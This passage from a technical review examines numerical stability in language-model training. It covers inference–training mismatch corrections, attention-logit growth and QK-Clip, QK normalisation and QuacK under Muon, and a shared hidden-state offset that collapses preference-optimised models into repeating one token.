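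Their theoretical case for pruning is weaker. They prove that if no logit differs between the engines by more than e, the error in the log-probability of a token with probability p is at most about 2e(1 − p). This bound is 1.8e for p = 0.1 and 2e for p = 0.000001 (own arithmetic), so it gives little reason to single out extremely rare tokens. Their second result gives a better reason. The inference engine is more likely to sample a rare token when rounding has raised its probability, so the errors in sampled tokens are biased in one direction. Pruning at this threshold would also miss the anomalous tokens in *LongCat-Next*, since a probability of 0.01 is thousands of times above the cut-off.

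Li and colleagues bound the change in expected reward from pruning by the maximum reward times the response length times the largest share of probability removed at any position. For a response of 16,384 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, that share must stay below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to guarantee a change of less than 0.01 (own arithmetic). They state that pruning removes almost no probability in nearly all contexts, but the guarantee depends on the context where it removes the most.

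VeXact's runs have no mismatch, so corrections can be tested more directly by comparing their runs with VeXact's. In the GRPO experiments with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correction that most closely tracked the VeXact run combined truncated single-token ratios with rejection of whole responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large. Rejection worked better when it compared the two engines at the same weights than when it compared the updated policy with the sampling policy, since the second comparison mixes numerical error with ordinary learning. Kernels with a fixed order of addition run more slowly, so a developer could use them for a short reference run, tune the thresholds of a faster correction against it, and then train at full speed.

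## Growth of logits and loss spikes in transformers

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Engineers often link spikes to growing logits. A transformer has logits in two places, and the two kinds cause different problems.

The output logits are the scores for each possible next token. To compute them, the network multiplies its final hidden state h, a vector that depends on the text so far, by a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary.

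The attention logits belong to the layers inside the network, where they control how much information each position in the text takes from earlier positions. An attention layer has several heads, each with a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by W_Q to get a query q, and the vector at an earlier position by W_K to get a key k. The attention logit for that earlier position is

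ℓ = q·k/√d,

where d is the number of entries in q. Softmax turns these logits into attention weights that add up to 1.

### Why large attention weights are risky

An attention logit contains the product of two weight matrices, so doubling both matrices quadruples it. If two positions have logits that differ by 1, the one with the higher logit gets 73% of the attention. Doubling both matrices raises the difference to 4 and that share to 98%. Doubling them again raises the difference to 16, and attention is then saturated, with the other position getting about one ten-millionth (own arithmetic). If a head works best when it attends to a single position, training keeps increasing the difference between the logits, as it does for a softmax policy whose optimum is at infinity.

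Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, focus on how much the logits change in one update. If an update changes q by Δq and k by Δk, then

√d Δℓ = Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk.

Large keys amplify changes in the queries, and large queries amplify changes in the keys. If a head has one query weight and one key weight, both equal to w, raising each by 0.1 changes the logit by 0.21 at w = 1, by 2.0 at w = 10 and by 20 at w = 100. With large weights, a single update can move nearly all of a head's attention from one position to another. Later layers then receive unfamiliar inputs, and the gradient and the loss can jump (own explanation).

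The optimiser can make logit growth worse. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the gradients of each weight matrix and then makes all singular values of the result roughly equal. Its updates, like Adam's, do not shrink with the gradient, so saturation does not slow changes to the weights.

### QK-Clip and its resemblance to projection

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a language model it released in 2025, with Muon and a rule called QK-Clip. The rule works as follows for standard attention.

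1. Make the ordinary optimiser update.
2. For each head, take the largest attention logit S that it has produced since the previous update.
3. Compute γ = min(1, τ/S), where τ is a threshold such as 100.
4. Multiply the head's query and key matrices by √γ each, which multiplies all its logits by γ.

If a head's largest logit is 400 and the threshold is 100, γ is 0.25. Both matrices shrink by half, which reduces every logit in the head to a quarter of its size, so the largest becomes 100. Heads whose largest logit is below the threshold do not change.

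Like projection, QK-Clip changes the weights only when they exceed a limit, and then brings them back within it. But it doesn't confine them to a bounded set. In a head with one query weight u, one key weight v and inputs of size 1, the limit uv ≤ 100 allows u to be a million if v is 0.0001. The allowed set is also not convex, since it contains (20, 0.1) and (0.1, 20) but not their midpoint, (10.05, 10.05). And QK-Clip doesn't move the weights to the nearest allowed point. From (40, 10) it moves them to (20, 5), a distance of 20.6, although the allowed point at about (39.5, 2.5) is only 7.5 away (own calculations).

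The limit also covers only the logits the head has just computed. Other text may produce larger logits, so the allowed set changes with every batch. Convergence results for projection onto a fixed convex set therefore do not apply to QK-Clip.

QK normalisation limits the logits by rescaling every query and key to a standard length before the model multiplies them. With 64 entries per vector, root-mean-square normalisation gives each one a length of 8, so before any learned scaling factors are applied, no logit can exceed 8 × 8/√64 = 8 (own arithmetic). The weight matrices can still grow without limit, but multiplying them by a constant no longer changes the logits.

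This method does not suit multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing compressed keys. Normalisation needs the full keys, which MLA avoids computing when the model generates text.

### Comparisons in pretraining

Anson and Aitchison propose QuacK, which limits the change in the logits instead of their size. It sets the learning rate of W_Q in inverse proportion to the norm of W_K, and the learning rate of W_K in inverse proportion to the norm of W_Q. Suppose the optimiser's update to W_Q has norm at most D before multiplication by the learning rate η_Q. For inputs of length 1, the term Δq·k in the change of a logit is then at most η_Q D‖W_K‖, which doesn't depend on ‖W_K‖ because η_Q is proportional to 1/‖W_K‖. The same argument covers q·Δk, and the product Δq·Δk stays bounded if neither matrix shrinks towards zero.

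As with Kamal's adapted step sizes, the positive factors do not move the zeros of the drift. But limited changes can still add up, so QuacK does not bound the logits over an infinite run (own remark).

They compared the methods by pretraining models of about a billion parameters for 5,000 steps with Muon, at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03. At the lowest rate, all the methods performed about equally well, with QK normalisation slightly ahead. The next table shows the differences at higher rates.

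| Method | What it limits | Standard attention | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalisation | Length of each query and key | Best overall | Impractical for generating text |
| QK-Clip | Largest logit in each head | Behind at 0.003, unstable at 0.03 | Further behind at 0.003, unstable at 0.03 |
| Lower fixed rate for query and key weights | Speed of those weights | Stable, but behind QuacK | Stable, but behind QuacK |
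| QuacK | Change in logits per update | Slightly behind QK normalisation | Best practical method |

Without any of these methods, an MLA model at a learning rate of 0.003 never got below a loss of 4.5, and the run was stopped after about 1,500 steps. In another test at a rate of 0.03, lowering the rate for only the query and key weights stabilised training. This is good evidence that the updates to those weights caused the instability. QK-Clip may fail at high rates because it acts only after an update has changed the logits (own explanation).

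The comparison covers one dataset, one family of architectures and short runs. It includes four settings of QuacK but only two thresholds for QK-Clip, 30 and 100. QK-Clip's failure at a learning rate of 0.03 does not show that it is unsafe at the lower rates where all the methods worked.

Even QK normalisation can fail to control individual heads. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model based on OLMo-3-7B, which normalises the queries of all heads in a layer together, and likewise the keys. When the team trained the model with Muon, the attention logits kept growing, a few heads had unusually large queries and keys, and the gradient norm eventually spiked.

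The original OLMo-3 design trained with Muon showed the same instability, so the new architecture was not responsible. The team compared Muon with AdamW and concluded that the main cause was combining Muon with layer-wise normalisation. Muon processes the matrices of all heads together, and layer-wise normalisation fixes only their combined scale. Normalising each head separately kept the logits bounded.

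The model has 32 heads of dimension 128. Without learned scaling factors, normalising each head separately limits a logit to about 11. Under layer-wise normalisation, a logit can reach 362 if a single head contains the entire norm of the layer's query and key vectors (own calculation).

However, the team kept layer-wise normalisation in the main run for a fair comparison with OLMo-3-7B. That run processed 5.73 trillion tokens and finished its first stage with a training loss 0.091 below OLMo-3-7B's. The growing logits and gradient spikes were signs of instability but did not prevent successful training.

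### Fine-tuning a model that already has large attention logits

The evidence from fine-tuning is different, partly because training starts from a working model. *Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, 2026) studied self-distillation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In this method, a student model generates responses and learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher, which receives extra information such as a demonstration. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

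Before fine-tuning, the largest attention logit was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded QK-Clip's usual threshold of 100. These heads put most of their attention on a fixed position, and their large logits come from biases added to the queries and keys. After training with AdamW, Muon or Muon-RT, the largest logit was within 1% of its original value, and the norms of the query and key weights had changed by less than 0.05%.

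By my arithmetic, a threshold of 100 would have multiplied the query and key weights of the head with the largest logit by about 0.14 each. Das and colleagues instead gave each head its own threshold, 10% above its largest logit in the first ten steps. They then measured accuracy on tool use and science questions.

| Optimiser | Tool use, no clipping | Tool use, with clipping | Science, no clipping | Science, with clipping |
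|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon without momentum | 69.1% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Muon with momentum | 66.9% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 68.8% |
| Muon-RT | 74.2% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Muon-RT, clipping the teacher too | 74.2% | 67.3% | 71.8% | 70.1% |

Clipping lowered accuracy only with Muon-RT, the paper's own optimiser. Muon-RT replaces momentum with the difference between the student's and the teacher's weights, which reflects the direction of the student's recent updates. When QK-Clip shrinks one of the student's heads, it adds a large component to this difference that is unrelated to learning. Because Muon-RT uses the difference as momentum, later updates shrink the head further. After a clip with γ = 0.90, the effect takes about 225 updates to fade, almost as long as the 252-step tool-use run.

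This mechanism is plausible, but it explains little of the lost accuracy. Clipping the teacher in the same way removes the artificial difference, but it recovered only 1.3 of the 8.2 points lost on tool use and slightly lowered accuracy on science. Some of the variation may be noise or sensitivity to settings. Halving the share of the teacher–student direction in each update, from 10% to 5%, cut tool-use accuracy to 67.0%, below the 69.1% obtained without that direction. The gains for plain Muon are also hard to attribute to preventing logit growth, because the logits hardly grew (own assessment).

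### A shared offset in the output logits

Output logits can cause a failure that the training loss does not register. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found this in preference optimisation, which trains a model on ranked responses without sampling new ones. Their main method scores a response by its average log-probability per token, s. For a preferred response and a rejected one, the loss is

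−log σ(β[s(preferred) − s(rejected)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

For longer lists, the loss compares each response with all those ranked below it.

After 504 steps of training on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, Llama-2-7B ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of its sampled responses were degenerate, and almost all repeated the meaningless token "textt". Of 17 base models trained this way, 14 collapsed within six times as many steps.

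The cause was a shift in the final hidden states. Li and colleagues subtracted the base model's hidden state from the trained model's at each position and averaged the differences. The resulting vector, b, pointed in nearly the same direction for different prompts and for preferred and rejected responses. Adding b to every hidden state adds Wb to the output logits at every position, which raises the logits of the same tokens each time.

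Suppose the base model's most likely token has a logit m higher than that of "textt", and the offset raises the logit of "textt" by g relative to that token. If the most likely token had nearly all the probability before the offset, the probability of "textt" becomes about 1/(1 + exp(m − g)). For m = 20, this is 0.7% at g = 15, 12% at g = 18 and 88% at g = 22, so a steadily growing offset can produce an abrupt collapse. The log-probability of every other token falls by about ln(1 + exp(g − m)), so the scores of preferred and rejected responses fall together and their difference hardly changes (own derivation).

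The measurements are consistent with this explanation. In four collapsing runs, adding the offset to the base model lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token but changed their difference by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. Across 510 checkpoints, no such token was the most probable one at more than half of the positions while the median ratio g/m was below 1. However, a ratio above 1 does not guarantee collapse. The ratio reached 2.75 in Llama-3.2-3B, whose samples stayed nearly as fluent as the base model's.

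Li and colleagues also showed that the offset causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained base model made the repeated token dominate, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. In a collapsed model, subtracting half of Wb from the logits reduced degenerate responses from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Subtracting only the repeated token's share left 22% of responses degenerate, because another token took its place.

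Smaller steps only delay this failure. Two runs that trained all of Llama-2's weights, at peak learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, both collapsed when the sum of their learning rates over all steps reached about 0.00017. By the smaller-step test described earlier, this suggests that the drift caused the collapse. If the optimiser was Adam with its usual constants, no weight had moved by more than about 0.0012, excluding the effect of weight decay (own calculation).

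The loss also determines how far the offset grows. The logistic loss above always pushes the scores apart, but the push falls to about 1% of its initial strength once β times the score difference reaches 5. At β = 0.12, this requires a difference of about 42 nats per token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which sums log-probabilities over the whole response, reaches this point at about 0.3 nats per token with its usual settings. With DPO, the median ratio g/m was only 0.12 even after three times the base training budget, and no collapse occurred.

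DPO's reference model does not explain the difference. When Li and colleagues added a reference model to their per-token loss, 99% of the samples were still degenerate. The reference enters that loss only through differences between responses, so a fall in log-probability that the responses share still cancels. A KL penalty on sampled responses would behave differently, because if a policy always produced a token that the reference placed 20 nats below its most likely token, the divergence would be at least 20 nats per token (own remark).

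### Penalising the offset or the size of the logits

Li and colleagues tried to control the offset b directly. They first subtracted b from the hidden states when computing the scores of rejected responses, so that a growing offset no longer lowered those scores. They then penalized the norm of b, a smooth version of the largest entry of Wb, or both.

With these penalties, none of the four base models tested collapsed within three times the base budget. On Llama-2, the token that gained most received 19.8% of the probability that training had removed from other tokens, compared with 70.6% in a run without offset control. Pairwise ranking accuracy stayed between 0.94 and 0.96. The comparison does not include the norm penalty alone, so it does not show whether shrinking the offset is enough.

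The offset's norm is also a poor predictor of collapse. Llama-2 collapsed with a norm of 92, but with the penalty on Wb alone, the norm grew to 116 without a collapse because the offset no longer strongly favoured any one token. Even with the combined penalties, about half of the released probability went to punctuation and end-of-text tokens in OLMo models trained for six times the base budget.

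Another experiment tested whether the overall size of the output logits was to blame. The log-normaliser is

log Z = log Σ exp(z(i)),

where z(i) is the logit of token i. Some developers penalise log Z to stop all the logits from rising together, which would not change any probability.

The strongest penalty that Li and colleagues tried reduced log Z about 2.5-fold, from 76.0 to 30.5, and the largest entry of Wb by a similar factor, from 74.6 to 31.1. The model still collapsed, and one token received 65–66% of the released probability, compared with 74% without the penalty.

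Reducing the gain g from 75 to 31 may have made little difference because g was still large relative to m. If m is 20, a gain of 31 already gives the repeated token a probability of 0.99998 (own calculation). A stronger penalty might bring the gain below m. Li and colleagues treat the experiment as supporting evidence, because the size of a penalty's gradient does not show how much the penalty changes the optimiser's updates.

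### Loss spikes and divergence

No single logit value separates healthy runs from failing ones. An attention logit of 4,800 can occur in a working model, so rapid growth in a few heads is a better warning sign than size. For output logits, it is useful to compare a token's gain with the base model's preference for other tokens. In seven of nine collapsing models, the token that took over already had one of the eight largest entries in Wb, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues identified these early signs only after the runs had finished, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

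Large weights can produce either a temporary spike in the loss or divergence, even in the same problem. Suppose a query weight u and a key weight v give an attention logit uv, and the loss is (uv)²/2, which is smallest when the logit is zero. The next table shows the loss under gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and no noise, starting from v = 0.1 (own calculation).

| Updates made | Loss, starting from u = 5.5 | Loss, starting from u = 7 |
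|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 453 |
| 4 | 30 | about 7,300 |
| 5 | 40 | about 112 million |
| 6 | 1.7 | Still growing |
| 7 | 0.67 | Still growing |

When the logit is small, each update multiplies it by about 1 − 0.1(u² + v²). In both runs, the logit therefore overshoots zero and lands farther from it than before. In the run from 5.5, the overshoots also shrink the weights, and by the seventh update u² + v² has fallen from 30 to about 3. A step size of 0.1 is safe at that point, and the loss continues towards zero. In the run from 7, each overshoot enlarges the weights, as in the cubic example. With a step size of 0.02, the loss falls from both starting points without a spike.

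Only the run from 7 has unbounded iterates. Reports of transformer training usually use "divergence" more loosely, to mean a loss that rises and does not recover, even if the weights barely move. The collapse in *ECHO* fits neither description, because the ranking loss kept improving while the model lost its ability to write.
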